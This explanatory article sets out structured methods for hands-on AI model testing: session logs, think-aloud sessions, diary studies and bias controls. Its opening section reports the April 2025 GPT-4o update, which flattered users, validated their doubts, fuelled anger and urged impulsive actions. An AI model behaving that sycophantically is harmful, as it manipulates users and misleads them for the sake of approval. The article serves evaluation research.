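# Structured protocols for turning hands-on AI model testing into systematic evidence

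## Hands-on testing and what weakens it as evidence

Hands-on testing, informally called vibe-testing or a vibe check, means judging an AI model by interacting with it directly on tasks the tester chooses. A benchmark uses the same questions and scoring for every model, whereas a hands-on tester follows up on odd answers and comes away with an impression. Developers test this way before releasing a model, companies before buying one, and reviewers publicly on launch day. Testers' impressions often include information that benchmark scores don't, but they are hard for other people to check. The usual remedy is a protocol, a set of rules written before testing that covers who tests what, how they test it, and how they record and judge the results. Most of the methods come from the older fields of human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers), qualitative research and experimental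 design.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that such updates went through. Staff ran offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions on areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and safety evaluations, which mostly covered harm by malicious users. They also ran a small A/B test, giving the new version to some users and comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Finally, in what OpenAI called "vibe checks", internal experts spent a good deal of time talking to the model to catch problems the other checks might miss.

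The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, starting on Thursday 24 April and finishing the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. That night staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation), and on Monday they began a full rollback, which took about a day.

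Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it, because some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and that no evaluation in the launch process measured it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), gives a somewhat different account. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true, since people can discuss a problem in a chat channel without anyone raising it by that name in the launch decision. An outsider can't determine whether that happened, because OpenAI's public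 account preserves only the phrase "slightly off" from what the testers thought.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and A/B results look good. It also promised to give interactive testing more weight in the final decision, add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process, and announce subtle updates along with their known limitations. For some updates, it planned an opt-in "alpha" phase. OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had similarly promised users more ways to test and give feedback before deployment.

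The testers' unease carried information. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, thought the biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. With hindsight that seems right, but it is much harder to say what OpenAI should have done about the unease on 24 April. OpenAI had shipped five major updates to the model in the preceding year, and its post gives no figures on how many experts tested this one, how many of them disliked it, or how often they had disliked an earlier update that turned out fine. Their unease would mean little if they complained about every change of tone, but it should probably have stopped the launch if they had never complained before. Without a protocol, nobody could say how much weight the impression deserved, and advice to give such impressions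 more weight next time doesn't specify how much.

The A/B test was the more formal method, but its result was misleading. It measured whether users liked the replies and, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, whether they came back daily. Flattery can raise both. Controls alone therefore don't fix a test that measures the wrong thing, and hands-on testing is one of the few ways to discover the problem.

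### What testers notice

Hands-on testing can reveal qualities that benchmarks miss, most obviously tone. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's published report on that model, gives other examples in a section of staff impressions. Engineers found that the model did best when they gave it a long task and left it alone. When they steered it from the keyboard, the benefit was less clear, and some found it too slow. A score for finished tasks would not show how well the model fits each way of working. The engineers also saw that when a subagent (a helper instance that takes on part of a job) returned wrong information, the model worked out why and fixed the cause instead of simply trying again. However, its remaining mistakes were subtler and took longer to verify. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports similar observations from users who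 were asked what benchmarks miss.

Hands-on use can also reveal failures that no one thought to test for. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* acknowledges that they were right, and that neither the company's evaluations nor its own staff's use reproduced the problems at first. One cause was a bug that affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. After that, the software discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Users can trigger such a bug by leaving a session open over lunch, which a set of short test questions would not replicate.

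The Mythos Preview system card presents its impressions as "illustrative, rather than as evidence" for or against the formal evaluations. That label is fair for unstructured observation, but it means that extensive, careful use by experienced people counts for almost nothing in the assessment, which seems a waste. The main obstacles to counting it as evidence are selection bias, expectation bias and small samples.

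### Selection

Selection weakens hands-on testing as evidence when the prompts, outputs or testers that someone reports are not representative of those they could have reported. For example, a tester might try a prompt five times and post the funniest answer, or ask only about Python. The choice of prompts matters because, as Itzhak and colleagues found, rewriting prompts to suit a particular user can change which model comes out ahead. Testers differ too. Some of Anthropic's staff found Mythos Preview's dense writing quick to read, like notes from a competent colleague, while others struggled to unpack it, so a report from either group alone would mislead the other.

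Selection can also bias a careful experiment. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wanted to know how much AI tools speed up experienced programmers. Developers listed tasks from their own projects in advance, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. This allows a fair comparison among the listed tasks, but between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they left some tasks off the list because they did not want to do them without AI. Other developers declined to take part, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the selection problem worse.

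METR distrusts its own estimates. Developers who had also been in an earlier study took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because AI helps most with the tasks and people missing from the study. Randomising could not correct for this, since those tasks and people never entered the pool. Informal testers have the same problem, and they usually have no survey that would reveal it.

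### Expectation

Expectation distorts hands-on testing when testers' beliefs about a model change how they use or score it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They gave 162 people one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. Before starting, each person read a page that described their model accurately, as a stronger model from the same family, or as a weaker one. Everyone then used their model to recreate an image, write a job-application message and invent funny acronyms.

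Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. The gap narrowed after they used the model but did not close. How much people changed their minds depended on whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they had become in working with it. These changes were not reliably related to the quality of what people produced, which rose with the model's actual capability and was not detectably affected by the description.

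The descriptions did change how people worked, most clearly on the acronym task. People who expected a strong model sent more messages, but shorter ones, and submitted text about twice as close to the model's wording. So a tester's beliefs about a model can affect the transcript as well as the score.

The paper's main text reports significance tests for the gap before use but not for the part that remained afterward. The work was graded by GPT-5, one of the six models that participants used. Its grades correlated with those of human raters about as weakly as the raters' grades correlated with one another (about 0.3). Still, the grades did distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, so they were not pure noise.

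*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It tested *AI washing*, the practice of labelling an ordinary product as AI, with a standard computer mouse. People told that the mouse had AI assistance expected to do better with it, but they performed no better, and their reports after the task did not differ either. The two experiments may have had different results because moving a pointer gives quick, plain feedback, whereas the humour of an acronym is a matter of taste, which expectations can influence more easily. Morabito and colleagues saw their largest effects on the acronyms, which fits this explanation. But the acronyms also came last for everyone, so the effect may have built up over the session. It is safer for a tester who judges tone or helpfulness to assume that expectations will affect those judgements.

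### Small samples

A few trials are weak evidence of how often a model fails. Suppose a model fails one task in ten. A tester who tries ten independent tasks has about a 35% chance of seeing no failures, and a colleague who tries ten others may well see two or three. Their reports would disagree even though both were honest. Statisticians express this uncertainty as an interval around the observed failure rate, and the interval is wide for ten tasks.

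Language models add a second source of chance, because the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks its next word, and many testers set it to zero to try to remove this variation. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, warn that this does not guarantee identical output, since small numerical differences in the hardware can lead to different sentences and providers sometimes change a model without notice. They recommend repeating each experiment and reporting the spread of results.

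Public first impressions are often one person's work over one day. In *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, Willison (2026) wrote after about five and a half hours with the model that the challenge was finding tasks it could not do. Stating the hours helps readers judge how much to conclude, but another fifty hours on similar tasks would mostly confirm that the model can do such tasks. More data reduces random error but not bias from selection or expectation. METR's experiment had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

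### Exploring first, then confirming

Exploratory testing is used to find hypotheses, while confirmatory testing checks a stated hypothesis on new data. Most vibe checks are exploratory, which is a problem only when someone reports the results as confirmed.

The GPT-4o episode could have gone through both stages. "Slightly off" is too vague to test, but a few more hours of exploration might have turned it into a claim such as "the new version praises bad business ideas more often than the old one does". (Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when one user asked after the launch whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good idea, the model answered that it "has potential".) Testers could then have written thirty new business ideas, run them all through both versions, and counted how often each version praised a bad one. The cereal cafe should not be among them, because it came to attention for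 its absurd answer and including it would bias the result toward the claim. Testers can also pre-register the test, which means recording the prompts and the scoring rule before they run anything.

The people who score the answers should be blinded, meaning they should not know which version wrote which answer. Blinding directly addresses the effect of expectations, because a rater who cannot tell the new model from the old one cannot favour it on reputation. Morabito and colleagues want blinding, or at least a measurement of what raters expected, for any evaluation that relies on users' judgment. Blinding fails when the writing reveals the model, which sometimes happens. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview tends to use "wedge" and "belt and suspenders", so a rater who knew that habit could guess which answers it wrote.

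### The minimum session log

All of this depends on a session log, the complete record of one interaction. Even published research often lacks an adequate one. Baltes and colleagues cite a check of 85 papers on language models from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Of the 18 that used OpenAI models and shared their materials, five were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results.

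For hands-on testing the log needs at least the following:

- The exact model version, as the provider's full identifier and not the product name. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers could not readily tell whether they were getting the full model or a lesser version under the same name.
- The date, because commercial models change behind an unchanged label.
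- The settings, defaults included. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. Users soon reported that it felt less intelligent.
- The system prompt, with any memory or context files. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction that held Claude to 25 words between tool calls. A broader set of evaluations later tied it to a 3% drop on one test, and the company removed it.
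- The tools that the model could use, such as web search or a code runner. ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot can share an underlying model and still answer quite differently, because Copilot adds material from the user's project.
- The full transcript, including what the model asked its tools to do and what came back.
- Every attempt, including the ones the tester threw away. Without these nobody can tell a typical answer from the best of twenty.

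The tester's own notes, written during testing, belong there as well. They should include a line on what the tester had already heard about the model, which helps a later reader judge how expectations may have affected the results. Users of a consumer product often can't see the system prompt or the exact version, so those entries should be marked "unknown", which is roughly what Baltes and colleagues ask of researchers who study commercial tools. Detailed reports can also help developers find faults. Anthropic says users who sent in feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find the ones in Claude Code.

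### Which method for which question

What to do beyond keeping a log depends on what the tester wants to know.

| Question | Method | Kind of testing |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong? | Open exploration with a session log; diary studies, in which people note incidents over days or weeks of ordinary use | Exploratory |
| Why does it go wrong? | Think-aloud sessions, in which people voice their thoughts as they work with the model | Exploratory |
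| How often does it go wrong? | A coded failure log, which sorts incidents into defined categories, for a first count; then a prompt set with scoring rules fixed in advance | Exploratory, then confirmatory |
| Which model is better? | Blinded side-by-side comparisons, in which raters see two models' answers to the same task without the names | Confirmatory, if the testers fix the prompts and rules first |

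## Think-aloud sessions

A session log records what a tester typed and how the model answered, but it seldom shows why the tester typed it. If a tester asks the same question three times in different words, the first answer may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the tester didn't believe it. In a think-aloud session, the tester says what they are thinking while they work with the model, and a facilitator watches, records and mostly keeps quiet. Psychologists used the method to study problem solving long before usability researchers took it up in the early 1980s.

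### Saying and explaining

People who talk while they work may work differently. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, gave what became the standard answer to this concern. Psychologists distrusted introspection but readily accepted a subject's spoken solution to a puzzle. Ericsson and Simon thought that both kinds of report were data, and that using either required a theory of how people produce speech, just as weighing an object requires at least a rough theory of the balance.

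In their theory, short-term memory holds the few items that a person is attending to. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head will at some point hold "315", the product of 7 and 45. They can say it aloud with almost no effort because it is already in words (Level 1). If they are attending to something that isn't in words, such as the layout of a page, they must first find words for it, which takes time but brings nothing new to their attention (Level 2). At Level 3, people filter, infer or explain. To say why they did something, they may have to work out a reason they had never considered, and this can change what they do next.

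Ericsson and Simon expected thinking aloud to slow people down slightly without changing how they do a task, but expected explaining their thoughts to change it. A tester who mutters "that's longer than I wanted" while using a model is reporting a thought they already had. But if a facilitator asks why they trust a figure in the answer, they may go and check it, which they might never have done at home. The session would then exaggerate how often users catch wrong figures.

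People can't report well-practised steps, because those steps no longer pass through short-term memory. Someone who has used chatbots every day for years, for example, may reword prompts by habit and be unable to say how.

### Does talking change performance?

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, reported the results that are hardest to reconcile with this theory. They had 24 students do four kinds of task, sometimes silently and sometimes thinking aloud. Talking lowered accuracy at adding three-digit numbers by 14 percentage points. That fits the theory, which allows for interference when a task already fills short-term memory. But talking raised accuracy by 20 points when students chose the better of two gambles, a task where the theory predicted no effect. Accuracy on anagrams and pattern puzzles did not change significantly. Russo and colleagues concluded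 that researchers should check for such effects, known as reactivity, instead of relying on theory to rule them out.

Later evidence is more reassuring. A meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) found no evidence that asking people to think aloud changes their behaviour. Ericsson was testing his own theory, though with other people's data. *Tell Us What You Really Think* (Byrd, Joseph and colleagues, 2023) also found no disruption on a test of reflective reasoning.

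Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) ran the largest single experiment, reported in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*. They recruited 700 people online to play the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. They asked 640 to think aloud and gave the other 60 no such instruction. The silent group solved 53% of its problems, and the talkers solved 49% of the same ones, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). Talkers took an average of 125.1 seconds against 117.7, a statistically significant difference. Mostly the same problems were hard for both groups, so talking probably didn't change how people reasoned. With only 60 people in the silent group, though, a small drop in accuracy from talking remains quite possible.

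Getting people to talk was difficult. Software checked for a voice every 20 seconds and told quiet participants to say more, but about a fifth of the recordings still contained nothing relevant to the task. MeasuringU, a user-research firm, reports that thinking aloud roughly doubles the dropout rate in its studies. This selects for people who are willing to talk to a computer.

None of these tasks is much like judging a chatbot's answer, but usability tests come closer. *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests* (Hertzum, 2024) compared people who talked while using a product with people who used it silently and talked afterwards. Their success rates were about the same across 16 comparisons, but talking during the task made it take longer. It therefore seems reasonable to rely on task success in think-aloud sessions, but not on completion times.

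### Human and machine coders

Researchers usually keep these studies small because someone has to code the recordings by assigning passages to defined categories. Wurgaft and colleagues had two people turn 50 recordings into diagrams of each player's search for a solution. Each person took 8 hours and 15 minutes on average to finish the 50. At that pace, all 4,947 usable recordings would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagrammed all of them in under two hours for $74.

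All seven language models tested agreed with the human coders less than the humans agreed with each other, though the best came fairly close. Newer models may have closed the gap. But a tester's "hmm, fine, I suppose", which could mean approval or resignation, is harder to interpret than a player's "six times four". A tester who wants to use a model to code sessions should first code some by hand and compare the results, and should avoid having a model code complaints about itself.

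### Recent sessions with AI systems

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use Operator and Manus, two commercial agents that carry out multi-step tasks in a web browser. Each person attempted two of three tasks: planning a short holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development. On a usability questionnaire scored out of 100, Operator scored higher for the holiday (88.8 against 78.0) and Manus for the slides (90.6 against 69.8). The recordings help explain the reversal. Operator kept asking people to sign in to Google Slides, and one person complained that it was "throwing the job back at me". Each score came from only 9 to 13 people, so the complaint is probably more useful to a developer than the average.

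At least 14 of the 31 participants ran into an operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. When Operator froze, it often gave no error message, and many participants did not notice that anything had failed. One blamed the delay on "my own ignorance of the platform". The researchers could see the frozen screen and hear the participant take the blame. A follow-up survey would probably have missed this, since people can't report a failure they didn't notice.

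In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 developers at Microsoft using the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to work on 33 open bugs and feature requests in projects they already knew. The developers resolved 16, or 55% after excluding four that they dropped for unrelated reasons. Those who gave the agent the work piece by piece did better than those who pasted in the whole problem. In one session, the agent was running tests that seemed slow to finish. The developer knew from experience with the project that this meant the tests were failing, and began fixing the problem by hand without telling the agent, which would look like a pause in a session log.

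Other researchers have used the method more narrowly. In *How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (2025), students' remarks helped the researchers interpret video of their work with ChatGPT. The researchers found four strategies, which differed in whether the student or ChatGPT came up with the ideas and which of the two carried them out. In sessions for a thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), five people aged 24 to 66, including a translator and a physicist, evaluated an AI system's fact-checking. The facilitator asked them to "talk through" their decisions as they made them. That is close to asking for explanations, so it is better suited to finding confusing features than to measuring how well people judge claims.

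### Preparing a session

Testers should be people who would plausibly use the model for the job being tested. Before starting, the facilitator notes their experience with AI and what they have heard about the model. Experience can matter a good deal. Developers who had used Cursor before read the agent's explanations after 18% of responses that changed code, compared with 35% for the others, although only three of the 19 were in the experienced group. Most of Kumar and colleagues' developers and all of Shome and colleagues' participants were new to the kind of tool they were testing, so both studies mainly describe first encounters.

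An hour is enough for a set task of about 20 minutes, 15 minutes of free use and an interview. The set task lets the facilitator compare testers, while free use keeps the flexibility of ordinary hands-on testing. The two parts need separate write-ups because testers choose what they do in the free part. Shome and colleagues chose tasks that were familiar, feasible in the time and personal enough for people to care about the result. Kumar and colleagues let developers pick real problems from their own projects, which is more realistic but makes the developers harder to compare.

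Kumar and colleagues also told developers to focus on solving the problem, not on assessing the AI. This instruction suits most sessions because people who think they are there as critics will look for things to criticise. Teaching slides from the University of Edinburgh include a script that asks participants to say everything they are thinking, without planning or explaining it, and to "act as if you were alone, speaking to yourself". A UK government research blog, in *advice for better moderated usability testing* (2019), suggests telling people that the session isn't a test of them and that the team didn't design the product. A developer testing its own model can't honestly say the second, which is a reason to bring in an outside facilitator.

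### What the facilitator says

The safest prompt is "please keep talking". *Interview tips* (2014), from NNLM, a network of medical libraries, relays advice to count to ten before deciding whether to speak. It also suggests repeating the tester's last words as a question. If a tester says "that's weird", the facilitator can say "weird?" and wait.

Leading questions, which suggest their own answer, do more damage. Ericsson and Simon compare a subject who mentions a subgoal unprompted with one who answers "yes" when asked whether they used it. The second subject could say yes without remembering the subgoal. A tester who is asked "Did the tone bother you?" also learns that the facilitator cares about tone, and may look for it from then on. Testers' unprompted remarks therefore deserve the most weight, followed by answers to open questions and then answers to leading questions.

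Facilitators find it hard to stay silent. Hertzum and Kristoffersen, in *What Do Usability Test Moderators Say?*, categorised what moderators said in 12 sessions. During the tasks, 38% of their utterances were affirmations such as "mm hm" and 16% were prompts for reflection. Closed utterances outnumbered open ones by about two to one. According to *Talking About Thinking Aloud*, the most popular approach is now a more interactive one, in which moderators ask questions during the task, even though this is known to affect behaviour. The recording should include the facilitator's voice so that a later reader can tell which remarks followed a question. Facilitators should also refuse to help participants with their prompts to the model. If the software breaks and they have to step in, they should note the time.

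### Recording and marking

With the tester's consent, the facilitator records the screen and audio, then exports the full session log afterwards. A shared clock allows each remark to be matched to the text on screen. While watching, the facilitator marks the time of any surprise (the result is better or worse than the tester expected), repair (the tester corrects or rewords something, or undoes the model's work) and abandonment (the tester gives up on the model for that task). The facilitator also marks failures that the tester misses, such as Operator's silent freezes. Facilitators shouldn't diagnose causes during the session, since they will miss the next remark while writing.

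### The interview afterwards

The facilitator then uses the marks to run a retrospective interview, showing the tester the part of the conversation around each mark and asking what they remember thinking. Questions about particular events work better than general ones such as "how do you usually check answers?", which encourage people to make up a theory of their own behaviour. Ericsson and Simon take as their model an interview technique in which returning combat pilots described one occasion when they had felt disoriented, and what they had seen, heard or felt.

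Chat systems make it quick to collect people's thoughts after a test. In one study that Hertzum reviewed, people reread their chat history with a chatbot to recall what they had thought while testing it. These sessions took about 19 minutes in total, the same as sessions in which people talked as they went. In a study that replayed video instead, sessions took 87 minutes, compared with 50 when people talked as they went. Reviewing a session can also upset people. In another study in the review, researchers stopped the interviews of three out of five frail, elderly users, who found it stressful to watch their own mistakes.

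The interview is more likely to supply reasons than new problems. Hertzum concludes that people probably give more explanations and design suggestions when they talk after the task, but he found no overall difference in the number of problems identified. *Rethinking Thinking Aloud*, which compared methods on a library website, found that talking during the task and then reviewing it produced results comparable to talking during the task alone. In *No Two Developers Think Alike* (2026), researchers watched programmers use GitHub Copilot, then interviewed them for 25 minutes to fill gaps and follow up on what they had seen. A short interview about the marked moments is usually enough.

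### Typing, waiting and rephrasing

Website testers mostly click, which leaves them free to talk, but chatbot testers spend much of the session writing, and few people can compose one sentence while speaking another. A reminder to talk every 20 seconds would interrupt any long prompt. It is better to let testers type in silence and remind them once they have sent the message. Little is lost, because the screen recording captures the draft, including any words they deleted.

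Agents create the opposite problem, because they leave testers with long stretches of nothing to do. Cursor's users can work on something else while the agent runs, but the developers in Kumar and colleagues' study watched it live for 84% of their prompts. Some of that may be politeness, since people are unlikely to walk away while a researcher is watching. Shome and colleagues used the waiting time to ask participants what they thought was happening and what they expected next. The answers showed how participants understood the agents, but such questions can also prompt people to inspect a run they would otherwise have ignored. For runs longer than a few minutes, the facilitator can end the first part of the session once the tester has started the agent, and begin the second when the tester returns to check the result.

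Testers also rephrase until something works. The developers in *Sharp Tools* sent 8.2 prompts per problem on average, and about half of their requests for code changes asked the agent to fix an earlier change. By the time a tester gets a good answer, they often have a theory about which wording produced it, but the theory may be wrong because answers vary from run to run. After the session, somebody should run the failed wording and the successful wording several times each in fresh conversations. If both succeed about equally often, the tester was probably lucky. If the rewording came after a long exchange, the rerun should include that exchange.

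### From a remark to a hypothesis

In the following invented extract, dated 14 October 2026, tester T4 asks a model to shorten a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler.

| Time | On screen | Said aloud | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:05 | T4 pastes in a 300-word letter and asks for it to be half as long | "It rambles. I just want it shorter." | |
| 12:40 | T4 reads the new version | "Oh, that's much better. Hang on, where's the date? I gave him till the 30th." | Surprise |
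| 13:05 | T4 asks for the deadline back | Nothing while typing; then the facilitator says "Please keep talking" | Repair |
| 13:30 | The deadline is back, but two phone calls that the letter mentioned are gone | "Now it's lost the phone calls. It always does this." | Surprise |
| 14:10 | T4 copies the first version into a word processor and adds the date by hand | "Quicker to do it myself." | Abandonment |

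"It always does this" is the most quotable remark but also the least reliable, since T4 tried twice and the model left out a different detail each time. In the interview, the facilitator can ask T4 about the last time it happened. If T4 remembers a work email where the model left out the time of a meeting, that is worth recording as a lead, but it can't count as an observation without a log of that conversation.

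The observation should be plain and factual, so that anyone with the recording can check it. An entry might read: "14 October 2026, T4, exact model version, default settings. Asked to halve a 300-word letter, the model left out the deadline for a reply. T4 noticed within 35 seconds. After one correction the model restored the deadline and left out two phone calls."

Several hypotheses would fit it. The model may tend to drop deadlines, or it may drop whatever comes in the last paragraph, where T4 happened to put the date. One testable hypothesis is that, when asked to halve a letter that sets a deadline, this model version omits the deadline more often if it is in the last paragraph than if it is in the first. To test this, someone would write new letters with the deadline in each position and count the omissions. They would have to leave out T4's letter, like the cereal cafe in the GPT-4o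 example. The remark about doing it by hand is also worth keeping because it suggests how much the omission matters. T4 preferred the model's first version and needed only a few seconds to repair it.

### Few testers, a known model and an observer

Think-aloud sessions preserve the reasons and context that a score leaves out, but they are loosely controlled. Careful coding takes so long that samples stay small, and Kumar and colleagues warn against generalising broadly from their 19 developers. A problem that three out of five testers run into is still worth investigating.

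Testers usually know which model they are using, so the sessions don't control for their expectations. Shome and colleagues found that people were charitable towards the agents even when tasks failed, and thought novelty might be part of the reason. In a plain chat window, a facilitator can hide the model's name, but an agent's interface often reveals it.

The observer is harder to remove. The developers in Kumar and colleagues' study worked for a company that was promoting AI tools, and a researcher from the same company watched them. Kumar and colleagues list both as limitations. They also asked developers to use the agent for everything, after some pilot participants switched to editing by hand and stopped using it altogether. This produced more material about the agent but hid how readily people would have given up on it.

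When measuring performance, it is usually better to let people work without narrating. In *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), an evaluation of an interface for supervising coding agents, participants had 15 minutes per task and then took a comprehension test. The moderator kept time and gave technical help but did not ask anyone to think aloud.

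## Diary studies

In a diary study, people use a model for their own work over days or weeks and write short entries about what happened. This can reveal important things about the model that take too long to appear in a think-aloud session, which lasts about an hour. Without a facilitator present, researchers miss most of the participants' hesitation and muttering, but they learn about tasks that people actually needed to do.

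### What one sitting leaves out

A diary study is more likely than a single session to catch rare failures. If a model drops part of a document once in every fifty requests, a tester who sends eight requests in one session has about a 15% chance of seeing it happen, while one who sends ten a day for four working weeks has about a 98% chance. First impressions also fade. Novelty may make people forgiving, as Shome and colleagues suspected of their participants, and people who keep using a model may learn which requests it handles badly and stop making them. When a provider changes a model or the software around it, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, dated entries from before the change are often the only way to tell what is different.

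*Rambler in the Wild* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a diary study of a tool that turns dictated speech into text and uses a language model to tidy and rearrange it. It followed a lab study of the same tool, in which 12 people wrote on topics that the experimenter supplied. The lab participants had little reason to edit the result carefully and perhaps too little time to get used to writing by voice. In the diary study, 12 writers spent seven to ten days on three pieces of their own, such as letters and screenplays. Both studies found that some people dictated an outline and expanded it, while others talked freely and sorted out the text afterwards. The diaries also showed that people mostly used outlines for academic writing or text meant for other readers, and mostly talked freely for personal writing. The diary writers finished only 42% of the pieces in one go.

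Following the same people over time can also correct a conclusion drawn from a single survey. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice. Both times, those who rated their experience with an assistant more highly also reported larger productivity gains. Among 94 developers, however, changes in the experience rating did not reliably go with changes in the reported gains. Perhaps cheerful people give higher ratings to everything, though a sample of 94 could also be too small to detect a weak link.

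### When to write an entry

Asking participants for an entry at every use lets them record events while they still remember them well. Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *One Is Not Enough*, did this for four days with ten people who regularly used at least two AI services. They collected 129 entries, about three per person per day. That seems low for a group in which one person reported spending more than $10 a day on AI, so participants probably didn't record some uses. Trivial requests are the easiest to leave out, and if the form takes longer than the request, people may be discouraged from making the request at all.

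Setting a minimum number of entries doesn't ensure that a diary shows how often something happens. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten people to work without language models for four days and to write an entry whenever they felt the urge to use one, at least five times a day. The participants wrote 200 entries, an average of exactly five per person per day. Seven of the ten had said they normally used a language model more than 15 times a day, so the total probably reflects the instructions more than how often people wanted help.

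An entry at a fixed time, such as every evening, is easier to remember to write and doesn't interrupt the person's work. But someone who made twelve requests that day tends to recall the one that went badly wrong and the most recent one, and forget several that went fine. Evening entries are therefore useful for tracking how a person's opinion develops, but unreliable for counting failures.

In what psychologists call experience sampling, a phone alert prompts testers at random moments to record what they are doing. Testers don't have to decide what is worth recording, but most alerts arrive when they aren't using the model. If someone uses a model for 40 minutes of an eight-hour day, only one alert in twelve will arrive during use. Alerts are also much more likely to overlap with long sessions than with quick questions, and people ignore alerts when they are busy.

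Software can avoid most of this waste by sampling conversations instead of moments. It might pick one in five conversations at random and ask for an entry as each one begins. Testers may take extra care when they know they will have to describe a conversation, but asking at the start lets them record a prediction before they see the answer. They should also be free to write an entry whenever something goes badly wrong. Those extra entries can supply ideas for test prompts, but they can't count toward any estimate of how often the model fails.

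### The entry form

People will stop filling in a diary form that takes more than a minute or two. The form below has seven fields and includes an invented example from someone who uses a model to write up meetings.

| Field | When to fill it in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Before sending the prompt | Turn notes from an hour-long meeting into one page of minutes |
| Model and version | Before sending the prompt | Full identifier from the settings, or "unknown" if the product hides it |
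| Why this model | Before sending the prompt | "Last week's minutes were good" |
| Expected result | Before seeing the output | 80% sure I can send the minutes after less than 5 minutes of editing |
| Outcome | After using the output | Sent, once I had corrected two names and put back a missing decision |
| Time spent on repair | After using the output | 14 minutes |
| Link to the log | After using the output | Saved conversation, 12 November 2026, 16:40 |

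On their form, Pyo and colleagues asked people why they had chosen a model and how satisfied they were from 0 to 10, but not what they had expected. A score of 4 could therefore mean that the answer was poor or that expectations were high. Testers can help separate the two by writing down a prediction before they see the answer, because people who have seen a good answer easily believe they expected it. After fifty or so entries, testers can also compare their predictions with the results. If they were "80% sure" twenty times that the model would succeed and it succeeded only ten times, they expect too much of it.

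Diarists should describe the outcome without assigning blame. Three of Pyo and colleagues' participants tended to fault their own prompts when an answer disappointed them, and one compared complaining after a lazy prompt to a bad driver calling a Tesla a bad car. People who think this way will record some of the model's failures as their own mistakes. Whoever later categorizes the entries can decide on the cause from the log.

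### What three diaries found

In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) followed 25 patients in China for four weeks. The patients had conditions ranging from migraine to thyroid cancer, and most used general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. Every day they filled in a questionnaire about what they had asked, how much they trusted the answer, and any visit to a clinician. They produced 587 entries, 80 of which covered both a model and a clinician. Afterwards the researchers interviewed each patient for 30 to 90 minutes, using particular entries to prompt discussion.

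What patients wanted from a model changed as their treatment progressed. One woman with an inflamed ear consulted two models. Both urged an examination, and she went to hospital. A patient with thyroid cancer used a model to compare three kinds of surgery before her operation. Another patient, recovering from surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, asked every day about things like food and sleep. A tester who saw only one of these conversations could easily have concluded that patients use chatbots mainly for diagnosis, or mainly for reassurance.

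The diaries are better evidence of what patients did with the advice than of whether it was sound. Cao and colleagues corrected nothing so that they could observe normal use. They also paid $1.50 for each entry that described a consultation and nothing for a day without one, which may have encouraged some of the daily questions.

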